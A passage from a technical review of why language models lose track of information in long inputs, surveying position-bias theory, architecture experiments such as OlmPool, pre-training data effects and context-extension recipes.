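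Here ρ<sub>r</sub>(*x*) is the earlier formula for *r* layers, and *w*<sub>r</sub> is the share of the total weight on paths that go through attention *r* times. The last term is a spike at the final token, the only one that can reach the output without going through attention at all. The last column of this table uses α = 0.5 as an example:

| Position *x* | *H* = 1, no residual | *H* = 3, no residual | *H* = 3, with residual |
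|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.38, plus the spike |

The spike holds 12.5% of the total influence, which in a 2,048-token input is nearly 400 times the share of a token in the middle. Influence is therefore high at the start, low later on and high again at the very end.

Chowdhury tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, with random weights and inputs of 2,048 tokens. Chowdhury measured how strongly the output at the last position responded to each input token. The ranking of positions by measured response matched the formula's ranking almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing the rotary position encoding made almost no difference, because rotating a random vector produces another random vector of the same kind. Two untrained GPT-2 models, which encode position differently, produced the same U-shaped curve.

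The curve for the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B, averaged over 200 sequences from a question-answering dataset, was still U-shaped. Its highest point was about 1,000 times its lowest, compared with about 100 times before training. Training added sharp local peaks, for instance where one document ended and another began, and spread the spike at the end over the last 10 to 15% of the tokens. Chowdhury argues that ordinary pre-training has trouble raising the middle of the curve because the training signal reaches those positions through the same weak paths.

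The theory explains the left side of the U better than the right. In the three-layer example, a passage nine tenths of the way through the input has an influence of 0.42, compared with 0.66 for a passage in the middle, and only the final token gets the spike. But in Liu and colleagues' test, the answer is in a passage of many tokens, and models did well when that passage came last. An untrained network has no such advantage for late passages, so training must have produced it, perhaps with help from the position encoding.

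The valley is also much shallower than the factorial suggests. Without residual connections, the midpoint of the context in a 24-layer network has an influence of about 10<sup>−26</sup> under the formula. With them, the middle keeps some influence because many paths go through attention only once or twice. A ratio of 100 to 1 is a strong bias, but training might plausibly overcome it, and Chowdhury does not claim otherwise.

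### From random weights to trained models

An earlier MIT paper, *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), had already derived the bias towards the start. It treated attention as a graph in which each token links to the tokens it can draw on. The first token is the only one that every other token can reach. The paper proved that, as the number of layers grows, every token's cumulative attention converges on the first token, whatever the text. Restricting attention to a window of nearby tokens slows this convergence but doesn't prevent it. Real models with dozens of layers don't collapse in this way, probably because they have residual connections, which the theorem leaves out.

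*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds residual connections back into the analysis. The paper argues that the causal mask moves influence towards the start of the text, while residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens move it towards the end. The result depends on the balance between attention and the residual connection in each layer, written as α. If α is fixed, the final token's spike in influence shrinks as layers are added. At α = 0.5 and 24 layers, that token would have less than a ten-millionth of the influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore measured the balance layer by layer in ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters.

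They then compared the predicted influence of each position with the measured influence. They scored the error as the average distance, as a fraction of the input's length, that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the error was 0.62 without residual connections, 0.60 with a fixed half-and-half mix, and 0.09 with the measured mix. They also strengthened or weakened the attention step in six models, and the profile shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

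This is good evidence that the theory describes how influence spreads through trained models. It is weaker evidence that training is not responsible, because training produced the measured mix. Chowdhury makes this objection to an earlier version of the work. Herasimchyk and colleagues object in turn that Chowdhury's formula gives a falling curve with a spike on one token, not the broad U seen in trained models. Both objections seem logically sound to me. Chowdhury's theory covers networks before training and Herasimchyk and colleagues' theory covers them afterward, but neither explains how training turns the first profile into the second.

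Huan and Yuan (2026) reach a more cautious conclusion in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*. They prove that a causal mask can amplify the influence of early tokens and that residual connections can preserve a bias towards the end, but that neither forces a U-shape by itself. The outcome also depends on the weights, the task and the data. *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (2026) does derive a U-shape, but there the advantage of recent tokens comes from a positional bias in attention. The theories agree on why the start has an advantage but give different explanations for the advantage at the end.

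The MIT team's own experiments suggest that training data also plays a part. They trained small attention networks on sequences of eight items, each followed by a label, and asked for the label of the item that matched a final query. When the matching item was equally likely to be in any position, the networks were still biased toward early positions, and the bias grew with more layers. A U-shape appeared only when the matching item in training was always the first or the last, and only in networks with a position encoding. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* describes both model design and training data as causes of position bias.

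### OlmPool

Nearly all large language models have causal masks and residual connections. A bias from these shared features might explain why long-context failures are common, but it can't explain why some models handle long inputs much better than others. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues studied that difference with OlmPool, a set of 26 models of about 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 140 billion tokens, then extended it with the same 10 billion tokens of long-context data, in sequences of 64K. The data, its order, the tokenizer and the learning rate were the same for every model.

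They varied four design choices, all of which developers have made for good reasons. Ai2's *OlmPool* (2026), a shorter account of the project, lists recent models that use three of them. The effects below are in points on HELMET at 32K, when a model differs from its comparison only in that respect:

| Choice | What it does | Reason for it | Found in | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK norm | Rescales queries and keys before they are compared | Stable training | Olmo 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 | 4 to 6, including a change in where the layer normalizes its vectors |
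| Grouped-query attention (GQA) | Lets several queries share one set of keys and values | Less memory in use | Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 | 2 |
| Sliding windows | Limit three layers in four to the nearest 4,096 tokens | Less computation | Olmo 3, Gemma 3 | 1 |
| Short pre-training sequences | Halve the length from 8,192 to 4,096 tokens | Cheaper pre-training | The previous generation of Olmo and Llama | 1 to 2 |

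The best model scored 56.4 and the worst 29.9, a drop of 47%. The worst combined GQA, sliding windows and a variant of QK norm that rescales each attention head separately. Adding up the separate losses would not predict a drop of that size. Four of the models without QK norm show how two of the choices interact:

| HELMET at 32K | Full attention | Sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| No GQA | 54.4 | 53.7 |
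| GQA | 52.4 | 44.8 |

Sliding windows lowered the score by 0.7 points without GQA and by 7.6 with it. Across several such comparisons, Bertsch and colleagues found that adding sliding windows to a model with GQA lowered scores by an average of 9 points. A plausible explanation is that each choice restricts attention, and that a network can compensate for one restriction more easily than for several. A model's count of the four choices explained 67% of the variation in scores, more than a regression that weighted each choice separately. The count is only a rough guide, though, since models with all four did no worse than models with three.

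The small effects in the first table are less certain than the large ones. When the researchers trained the same design from different random starting weights, long-context scores varied by up to 17% of the range across all the models, or about 4.5 points on HELMET. A loss of one or two points from a single choice could therefore be chance, but the 26.5-point difference between the best and worst models is too large for that. The interaction between GQA and sliding windows probably isn't chance either, since it recurs in several pairs. The effect of GQA is harder to isolate because changing it also changes the number of weights, so the researchers could not give the models being compared the same starting weights.

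Ordinary tests were poor predictors of long-context performance. The average score on 16 short-context benchmarks before extension explained 17% of the variation in later HELMET scores, and training loss explained 29%. Even HELMET scores at 8K before extension explained only 32%. A developer who compared two designs on these measures could pick the worse one for long context and not find out until pre-training was over.

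More training of the same kind did not close the gap. Bertsch and colleagues extended the Llama 3 design, the Olmo 3 design and the worst design with 1, 10 and 50 billion tokens. All three improved, but the worst design was still below after 50 billion tokens where the Llama 3 design was after 1 billion. The gap also persisted when they pre-trained the worst design and one like Olmo 3 for much longer, extending a copy of each at several points up to 2 trillion tokens.

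These results also help explain why researchers have found Llama 3 unusually easy to extend to longer contexts. Meta has not released the model's pre-training data, so the reason could have been the data or the design. On identical data, the Llama 3 design scored 52.4, compared with 47.5 for Olmo 3's and 46.9 for Qwen 3's, so at least part of the advantage comes from the design. An extension recipe that works well on Llama may therefore do worse on models with other designs.

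OlmPool is the strongest evidence for the architectural view, but it supports only part of that view. One of the four "architectural" choices, the length of the pre-training sequences, is a decision about training. All the models are base models, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap would survive post-training. Every design also got the same extension recipe, and a recipe tuned to the weaker designs might have helped them more.

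OlmPool also doesn't confirm the theory of position bias, since its scores are averages over whole tasks and don't show whether the weaker models failed on information in the middle of the input. Bertsch and colleagues did find that models with stronger attention sinks, measured by the attention on the first 100 tokens, tended to do better on long inputs. This weighs somewhat against the idea that attention to the start is the problem.

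### Whether training can remove the bias

The mathematical theories describe how strongly tokens at each position influence a model's output, which is different from how well the model can retrieve information from them. In ordinary text, the next word usually depends most on the words just before it, so even a perfect model would respond more to recent tokens than to distant ones. That pattern doesn't show whether the model can use information in the middle when the answer is there. Chowdhury says explicitly that the measurements don't capture retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between influence and retrieval to future work. Their main measurements also used inputs of only 256 tokens, far shorter than those on which users notice failures.

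Training can change which positions a model favours. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) studied retrievers, models that search engines use to match questions with passages. The researchers fine-tuned one version of Qwen3-0.6B on examples with answers near the start of the passage and another on examples with answers near the end. For answers in the first 100 positions, the version trained on early answers scored 0.672 and the one trained on late answers scored 0.415. For answers beyond position 500, they scored 0.407 and 0.702 respectively. Training on evenly spread answers made scores vary less with position. All the versions had the same architecture, so the architecture did not determine the direction of the bias.

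A similar method works on models that write answers, not just on retrievers, which only rank passages. In *Make Position Uninformative* (2026), researchers recorded a model's response when it was given only the document with the answer. They then trained it to give the same response when that document was mixed with others in random order, so that position carried no information. The training changed only a small LoRA adapter and needed no correct answers from people. It removed the lost-in-the-middle pattern in tests on six models. One of them, Vicuna-7B, still had a bias towards the end, which the researchers traced to the rotary encoding. Rotary encoding can evidently matter in a trained model even though it makes no difference in one with random weights.

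Llama 3's results on simple retrieval give further reason to doubt that the architecture sets a hard limit. The model has both a causal mask and residual connections, yet at each step of its context extension it could find a sentence planted anywhere in its input. The task is easy, but a model that couldn't access the middle of its input would fail it.

A modest amount of suitable training reduces position bias, but the gaps in OlmPool remained after fifty times as much context extension. Nobody has yet tried to close those gaps with training designed for the purpose.

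### Neither pre-training nor RLHF

Long-context failures can come from a model's architecture, not only from a training stage. Experiments that measure the effect of a stage compare two runs of the same network, so they can't detect a weakness that both runs share. Measuring the effect of the architecture requires keeping the training stages fixed and changing the network, as in OlmPool.

The architecture also affects what each training stage can do. After the same 10 billion tokens of context-extension training, one model scored 56.4 and another scored 29.9. Two laboratories may disagree about which stage matters because they started with different architectures.

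Fixing a weakness doesn't show what caused it. If a little fine-tuning removes a model's position bias, earlier fine-tuning didn't necessarily produce it, because the bias could have been there since initialization. Even if it was, the pre-training text may still be partly responsible, because pre-training had trillions of tokens in which to correct the bias. Results from models trained from scratch on recall tasks also suggest that the bias depends partly on what a model has to remember during training.

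## The view that pre-training text and its objective cause the weakness

On this view, long-context failures begin in pre-training. A model can predict most words in ordinary text from the few sentences before them, so it gets much practice using nearby text and little using distant text. The objective makes this worse because it averages the loss over all tokens. If one token in a thousand depends on something a chapter earlier, and a model cuts its loss on those tokens from 5 to 1 by learning to look that far back, its average loss falls by only 0.004. These numbers are invented, but they fit earlier work cited by Liu and colleagues, which found that a longer context improves the prediction of only a few tokens.

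### Base models compared with tuned ones

Liu and colleagues ran the first direct test, although the stage they suspected was instruction tuning. The instruction usually comes first in the example prompts, so fine-tuning on them might lead a model to give too much weight to the start of its input. In that case the base model should not have the U-shaped curve. They compared MPT-30B, an open model, with its instruction-tuned version, and three sizes of Llama-2 with the chat versions that Meta had made from them by SFT and RLHF. The gaps below are between the best and worst positions of the answer:

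| Model | Base | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MPT-30B | U-shaped, gap of nearly 10 points | U-shaped, gap of about 4 points |
| Llama-2 7B | Better only towards the end | Better only towards the end |
| Llama-2 13B | U-shaped, gap of 20 points | U-shaped, gap of 10 points |
| Llama-2 70B | U-shaped | U-shaped, almost unchanged |

Tuning did not create the curve in any of these models, and in two of them it made the curve shallower. With about 2,650 questions in the test, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the smaller gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The tuned models also answered more questions correctly overall.

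The result surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had found that base models favour only the most recent text. They suggest that the models in those studies, which had under a billion parameters, were too small to show anything else, and Llama-2 7B fits that explanation. They also guess, without having tested it, that base models learn to use the start of a prompt from web pages laid out like prompts, such as Stack Overflow questions and answers.

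Tuning is the last stage, so comparing the models before and after it measures its effect. For Llama-2, however, the comparison gives only the combined effect of SFT and RLHF, and one could have deepened the curve while the other flattened it. The inputs were also only a few thousand tokens long, so the test could not detect harm that tuning might do at 100,000 tokens.

Ruling out fine-tuning and RLHF doesn't prove that the pre-training text causes the weakness. A base model's behavior also depends on its design, and Chowdhury found a U-shape in networks with random weights. MPT-30B uses ALiBi, a position encoding that reduces attention to distant tokens, which could explain its advantage at the end of the input. The Llama-2 results also suggest that text isn't the only cause, since Meta trained all three sizes on the same mix of text, yet the smallest had a different curve from the other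 two.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues better supports the idea that training matters. Flan-UL2 is an encoder-decoder model, in which one half reads the input in both directions before the other half writes the answer. It was trained on inputs of at most 2,048 tokens. On inputs within that length, its accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by only 1.9 points, but on longer inputs its accuracy followed a U-shaped curve. Flan-T5-XXL, trained on sequences of 512 tokens, behaved similarly. Each model's weights were the same at every length, so in these models the bias depended on whether the input was longer than those in training.

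The researchers also considered whether a model might have learned from text to pay less attention to later search results, since the most relevant normally come first. They shuffled the distractors and stated in the prompt that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer was at the very start and rose slightly elsewhere, but the U-shape remained, so this habit, if it exists, explains little of the curve.

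### Models trained from scratch to recall lists

Few researchers can vary trillions of tokens of pre-training text, so Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) used much simpler data in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*. They borrowed two tasks from research on human memory, which has found that people also tend to remember the first and last items on a list best. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from random weights on 100,000 lists of 64 nouns.

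In the free recall task, the model had to output the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In the running span task, it had to output only the last few items, between one and seven of them, so the end of the list mattered most. A third version of the training combined the two tasks:

| Training task | GPT-2 Small and Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | Near-perfect recall, starting from the first items | The same |
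| Running span | Better recall closer to the end | The same |
| Both | U-shaped recall of the full list | Near-perfect recall, starting from either end |

Training that mostly demanded recent items produced the advantage at the end of the input, while training that demanded items evenly from across the input produced the preference for the start. Each network had the same design in all three conditions, so the training task must account for the differences between conditions. This helps explain where the advantage of late passages comes from, which theories of architecture had left open.

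After free recall training, the models recalled nearly every item, so their preference for the start was not much of a failure. It appeared in where they began their answers. Llama 3.2 1B still recalled nearly everything after the combined training. A model with spare capacity can apparently favour certain positions without making errors. Salvatore and colleagues attribute Llama's better recall to its greater complexity, but GPT-2 Large is not much smaller and the two models also differ in design, so size may not be the whole reason.

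To find out why an even demand favours the start, the researchers trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time, recalled the first items best and usually began with them. T5, an encoder-decoder model that reads the list in both directions, recalled items about equally well from every position and was about equally likely to begin with any of them. The researchers conclude that the preference for the start requires both an even demand and a network that processes the list in order. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ in many other ways, but the conclusion agrees with experiments by Wu and colleagues, in which small causal networks favoured early items even though the answers in training were evenly spread.

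*Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) argues that a transformer gets order information only from its position encoding, so a preference for early items must come from the training data or the task. This argument overlooks the causal mask, which imposes an order by itself. The paper does give a good example of how text could create such a preference. When a prompt numbers its options, a model may favor low numbers because they are more common in text.

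Salvatore and colleagues also tested the role of attention sinks. They disrupted attention in every layer where some head gave the first token more than 0.8 of the available attention on average. Free recall got worse across the whole list, especially for the first item, but running span did not change significantly. Among the models given the combined training, the disruption removed the U-shape in both GPT-2 models and lowered their overall recall, while Llama lost accuracy only near the start. Disrupting a whole layer is imprecise, but the stable running span scores show that it didn't simply break the models. Sinks apparently help these models recall distant items, which fits OlmPool's finding that models with stronger sinks tended to do better on long inputs.

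The researchers repeated the experiment with a task closer to pre-training than reciting nouns. The model saw a list of symbols, then a short run taken from it, and had to continue the run. When the runs came evenly from the whole list, or mostly from its end, the models did almost perfectly. When training combined both kinds of run, GPT-2 showed a pronounced U-shape and Llama a much shallower one.

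This shows that a mixture of demands can produce the curve, but the researchers did not measure whether ordinary text contains such a mixture in the right proportions. A stronger test would pre-train the same model design on several natural corpora that differ in how often the next word depends on distant text.

*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) provides some evidence for this view. It found U-shaped recall in Falcon Mamba 7B, a pretrained model that carries a running summary of its input instead of using attention. The curve therefore doesn't depend on attention, but Falcon Mamba also reads its input in order, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the training text from that of the design. Recall dipped more in the middle when the items in the input all had the same relation to one another than when the relations varied.

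### Long distances are rare in training

An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, give a more mechanical explanation. With rotary encoding, attention depends on the distance between two tokens, and a model gets far less training on long distances than on short ones. A sequence of *L* tokens contains *L* − *i* pairs that are *i* tokens apart. For a corpus *C* of sequences *s* with lengths |*s*|, the number of pairs at distance *i* is

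$$f(i) = \sum_{s \in C} \max(|s| - i,\ 0)$$

SlimPajama is a public pre-training corpus of 627 billion tokens. When it is cut into sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, less than 20% of the token pairs within those sequences are 1,024 or more tokens apart, and less than 5% are 1,536 or more apart.

Short documents are only a small part of the reason. Even if every sequence were exactly 2,048 tokens long, the formula would give only 25% and about 6%. On this account, the length of the training window matters more than the choice of documents. For the same total number of tokens, a distance of 1,536 occurs two and a half times as often in full sequences of 4,096 tokens as in full sequences of 2,048.

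To test whether these counts matter, An and colleagues trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens of SlimPajama, one with a 2K window and one with a 4K window. After every 10 billion tokens, they hid four six-digit numbers in increasingly long text. They defined a model's effective length as the longest text in which it could still find two of the numbers.

The 4K model reached an effective length of 1.4K after 400 billion tokens, while the 2K model needed about a trillion. But when each model's effective length reached 1,280 tokens, its training data had included about 100 billion token pairs at that distance. This is good evidence that how often a distance appears in training affects effective length, though it comes from only two training runs. At 1.4K, the 4K model could use only about a third of the length it was trained on.

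If rare distances are the problem, a model might do better if it treated distant tokens as closer than they are. An and colleagues' method, STRING, does this without any training. It leaves short distances alone and subtracts a fixed amount, by default a third of the context window, from all distances longer than that amount. It then adds back 128 so that the nearest tokens remain the nearest. In a model with a 128K window, two tokens that are 120,000 apart would count as about 76,000 apart, a distance that was more common in training. Some pairs at different distances now look the same to the model, but this does surprisingly little harm:

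| Test, at lengths up to 128K | Model | Original | With STRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hidden numbers | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 95.2 |
| RULER | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| RULER | Llama 3.1 70B | 66.6 | 81.7 |
| RULER | Qwen2 72B | 53.7 | 84.6 |
| InfiniteBench, a mix of long tasks | Llama 3.1 70B | 45.3 | 56.9 |

Since the weights did not change, these models must already have had much of what they needed to find distant text. The gains were largest in retrieval. On one InfiniteBench task, where the model must find the value paired with a given key, Llama 3.1 70B improved from 2% to 76%. The 8B model's score on RULER's aggregation tasks, which require combining information from the whole input, rose only from 36.2 to 37.6, so those failures probably have another cause.

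STRING's success fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because shortening distances could also help if rotary encoding weakened attention to distant tokens for some reason unrelated to training. The researchers also tried four other methods, configured to avoid the longest third of distances or compress them into the rest. With these methods, the 8B model scored 74.4 to 76.8 on RULER, slightly below its original 77.0. Avoiding rare distances is therefore not enough, and how a method reassigns them also matters.

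On this account, later training stages can also cause the weakness. Llama 3's pre-training used sequences of about 8K tokens, so the model was first trained on distances of 100,000 tokens during context extension. If it had too little training on them, context extension was too short or had too few long sequences. An and colleagues say that long distances are under-trained in both pre-training and post-training.

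Counting pairs also ignores whether the distant token is useful. In a long document where nothing on page 40 depends on page 1, the formula counts many long distances, but learning to use them would not improve the model's predictions. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) studied this difference in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* by measuring how much each rotation in the position encoding contributes to attention. In a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B with random weights, fast and slow rotations contributed about equally. In the trained model, most of the contribution came from a narrow range of slow rotations, and this pattern was similar across different kinds of prompt.

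They explain which rotations a model learns to use with a trade-off. A fast rotation separates nearby positions well but soon repeats, so two different distances can look alike. A slow one covers more ground but blurs nearby positions. If the useful information lies within *W* tokens, the best speed is the fastest that stays unambiguous over that range, which is half a turn in *W* tokens:

$$\theta^{*} = \frac{\pi}{W}$$

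For information up to 1,000 tokens away, the best rotation would take 2,000 tokens for a full turn. The researchers tested the formula on a two-layer attention network with artificial sequences made of blocks, where all the tokens in a block shared a hidden value. Every sequence had 4,096 tokens, and only the block length varied, from 32 to 2,048. As the blocks got longer, the network relied on slower rotations, with speed roughly proportional to 1/*W* and a fitted constant of 3.02, close to π.

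The number of pairs at each distance was the same in all these runs, so the change must have come from how far the useful information reached. This is direct evidence that training data shapes how a network handles distance. However, the network was very small, and the experiment measured which rotations it used, not whether it could answer questions about a long text. The result still suggests that developers who want long-range recall should look for text with long-range dependencies, which long files may not contain.

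### Why some studies don't find the curve

If pre-training built in the U-shaped curve, studies should find it consistently, but they have not. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, noticed that the studies that found the curve had mostly used inputs under 6,000 tokens, while one that didn't find it had used about 100,000. They suspected that the curve depended on the share of the context window that the input filled.

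They tested six open models with context windows of 8K, 32K or 128K tokens. Each question depended on a short passage, which they placed at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text that filled between 6% and 100% of the window. Some questions were about a stated fact, such as whether Julie is younger than Julian, and others required the model to combine facts.

The curve appeared in inputs that filled no more than about half the window. It was deepest at around 38% full for questions about stated facts and around 25% for those that needed reasoning. In fuller windows, the advantage of the start disappeared while the advantage of the end remained. At full length, models tended to do best with the passage at the end and worst with it at the start, rather than in the middle.

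The bias also seems to affect finding information more than reasoning about it. When a model correctly answered the question about the stated fact, its accuracy on the matching reasoning question depended much less on position.

The position-frequency account can explain part of this pattern. An input that fills half the window contains no distances longer than half the window, so the model doesn't have to use the rarest ones. In a full window, information at the start is at those rare distances from the question. An and colleagues tested 13 open models and found the same weak spot, with most failures in the first third of the text. But their account doesn't explain the U-shape in shorter inputs, because a passage in the middle is closer to the question than one at the start and should be easier to find. Explaining the U-shape requires another factor that favours the start, such as the causal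 mask or an even demand for recall.

Veseli and colleagues suggest that the curve is strongest in shorter inputs because models are trained mostly on short sequences in pre-training, or because short texts themselves favour the beginning and end. They tested neither idea, and they used only the instruction-tuned versions of the six models, so their results can't show whether pre-training or later training produced the pattern. Their finding that the curve weakens once inputs fill more than half the context window doesn't always hold. In Liu and colleagues' test, the 13B and 70B Llama-2 models still had U-shaped curves with twenty passages, which must have filled most of the 4,096-token window because a few of the inputs were too long for it.

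### Current models

On short inputs, the curve is now much shallower. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* repeated the twenty-passage test with 500 questions in each of four languages, placing the answer in one of five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 3.5 for Qwen3-8B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Qwen3-1.7B had a wider gap in some other languages, including 9.8 points in Spanish. Most of the models still had a U-shaped curve.

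The gaps for the largest models may be mostly noise, because the highest of five scores will exceed the lowest even if position has no effect. With 500 questions, accuracy of about 65% and a correlation of 0.8 between positions, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 2.2 points. The shared U-shape suggests that some bias remains, but it could be very small.

This test was also easier than Liu and colleagues' original because its wrong passages were random rather than related to the question. Twenty passages fill only a tiny fraction of DeepSeek-V4's million-token window, far less than the share at which Veseli and colleagues found the deepest curve. The results therefore provide little evidence about performance on inputs of several hundred thousand tokens.

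Position mattered less still when the DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering. In 38% of the questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered better with reasoning, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting passages. In another 28%, it had not picked out the most relevant passage. Some apparent failures to read the middle may therefore be failures to compare passages. This kind of reasoning also depends a lot on post-training, which makes it harder to infer anything about pre-training from a finished model's curve.

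How much the remaining bias matters depends on the task. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work in which position made little difference in practical search-based systems, because both correct and misleading passages have more influence at the start and end of the input.

Current models still have a large position bias in other tasks. *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026) gave models a long list of candidate steels and asked them to choose which to test next. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose almost nothing beyond the first 100 places. Gemma 4 31B chose from more of the list but still favoured certain parts of it. Splitting the list into small batches made the bias much weaker. A model that can retrieve any entry on request may still not consider them all when it has to choose.

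## The view that context extension and mid-training decide the outcome

On this view, a model's long-context failures depend mostly on what happens between pre-training and fine-tuning, because that is when it is first trained on long sequences. The developer may extend the context too briefly or on unsuitable text, or may extend it well and then weaken the model's long-context ability by training it further on other data. Researchers can test these possibilities with fairly little compute, because they can start many runs from one pre-trained model.

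### Starting with short sequences

In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues at Meta (2023) extended the context of Llama 2 and tested whether starting training on short sequences harms a model. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on sequences of 32,768 tokens. Three others started with 4,096 tokens and switched to 32,768 after 20, 40 or 80% of training. All four trained on the same total number of tokens.

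| Switch to 32K | Compute saved | NarrativeQA | Qasper | QuALITY | QMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | – | 18.5 | 28.6 | 37.9 | 11.5 |
| After 20% | 10% | 20.0 | 28.1 | 38.8 | 12.1 |
| After 40% | 20% | 20.1 | 27.0 | 37.4 | 12.4 |
| After 80% | 40% | 18.5 | 25.0 | 38.3 | 11.0 |

The first three tests ask questions about long documents, and the fourth asks for summaries. If short sequences did lasting harm, the model in the first row should have been clearly the best. It was best only on Qasper, where the model with the latest switch scored 3.6 points lower. The training loss also settled within a few thousand steps of each switch.

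However, even the model that switched latest did a fifth of its training at the full length. Developers now use a far smaller share. The smaller Olmo 3 model had 50 billion tokens of context extension after about 6 trillion tokens at 8K, which is under 1%. The experiment shows that a model can start short and catch up, but not that it can do so with so little long-context training.

Training on long text was also not enough by itself. In early experiments, Xiong and colleagues asked models to return the first sentence of their input. With Llama 2's original rotary encoding, a model could not retrieve text from more than 4,000 to 6,000 tokens back, even after extensive training on long sequences. The researchers then slowed the rotations by raising the encoding's base frequency from 10,000 to 500,000. After 80 billion tokens of training, the modified model could do the task across the full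 32,768 tokens. A developer who chose good data but kept the old base frequency would have blamed the data, or pre-training, for a fault in the extension recipe.

### Choosing the text

Xiong and colleagues next tested how much the long documents contributed. When they extended Llama 2's context using its original data, it improved on Llama 2 by 60% on QuALITY. The improvement was 67% when they removed most of the long documents, 65% when they gave the long documents more weight, and 76% when they used a new mix of better text. They concluded that the quality of the text matters more than its length.

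That conclusion may be too strong. Llama 2 had a window of 4,096 tokens and the test prompts ran to 16,384, so any version that could process the whole prompt had a large advantage over it. Much of the gain may have come from adapting to the new position settings, which a model could do on short documents packed into long sequences. Removing the long documents did reduce the gain in summarization from 45% to 37%.

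Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, ran a more careful set of comparisons while developing ProLong. They trained Llama-3-8B, which had an 8K window, on 5 billion more tokens in sequences of up to 64K. They changed one ingredient at a time and gave every version the same fine-tuning before testing it. The scores below are averages on HELMET tasks at 32K and 64K. In each case, 60% of the training text was long and the rest was the same short text.

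| Source of long text | Recall | Learning from examples in the prompt | Average of six task types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 84.1 | 67.5 | 50.9 |
| Scientific papers | 90.3 | 68.0 | 51.4 |
| Code repositories | 99.2 | 61.2 | 52.3 |
| Books | 94.9 | 72.2 | 53.8 |
| Books and code, half each | 96.0 | 73.9 | 54.6 |

Code was best for recall and worst for learning from examples, so the type of long text affects which long-context skills a model gains. The researchers joined the files in each code repository into one document without sorting them by dependency. This could place a file far from one it relies on, so that using distant text would help the model predict what comes next.

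The best average score came from training on 60% long text, and a model trained only on long text did much worse, even on long tasks. Two common checks would have missed this. The model's average prediction loss on books kept improving as the share of long text rose, and base models trained with a high share did better at recall and at question answering over retrieved documents. The harm appeared only after fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on long text is a poor starting point for general fine-tuning.

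Someone who chose a data mix by testing ProLong's base models would have picked the wrong one, and could then have blamed fine-tuning for the result. Base-model scores were misleading in the same way in the short-task experiments of Akter and colleagues and of Springer and colleagues.

The choice of short text also affected long-context performance, with average scores ranging from 52.0 to 54.6 across four choices when the 60% of long text was held constant. Web text selected for its educational value did worse than a varied mix that included mathematics, Wikipedia and questions with answers.

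Gao and colleagues also found that training on sequences longer than those in the test improved scores. They trained two copies of a model already extended to 64K on 4 billion more tokens each, one at 64K and the other at 512K. At a test length of 64K, the copy trained at 512K scored 98.5 on recall and 32.9 on ranking documents, while the other scored 95.0 and 28.0. The reason may be that longer sequences contain more pairs of distant tokens. By An and colleagues' formula, eight full sequences of 64K contain about 128,000 pairs of tokens that are 48K apart, while one full sequence of 512K, with the same number of tokens, contains about 464,000.

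The final ProLong model was trained on 40 billion tokens in its long-context stage, about 5% of what Meta used for Llama 3.1, but it scored 49.4 on HELMET at 128K, compared with 46.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. The two models were also fine-tuned differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context extension. It does show that a long-context failure in a model of this kind doesn't necessarily mean the developer used too few tokens for long-context training.

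### Where later recipes disagree

Ettinger and colleagues on the Olmo team reached several similar conclusions a year later. They report that RULER scores rose when they used scientific PDFs as the long text, added artificial tasks to them, and trained for longer. In pre-training, they had joined documents end to end and cut the result at fixed lengths, which splits many long documents. For context extension, they instead fitted whole documents together with as few splits as possible, and scores at the longer lengths improved.

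To make the artificial tasks, they divided a document into sections of 8K to 32K tokens and picked out each section's most characteristic phrases. A language model then wrote exercises about these phrases and the passages that contained them. Some exercises required counting how many times a word occurred, while others required writing a summary, a quiz or a debate that drew on several passages. The model never needed the whole document as input to write the exercises.

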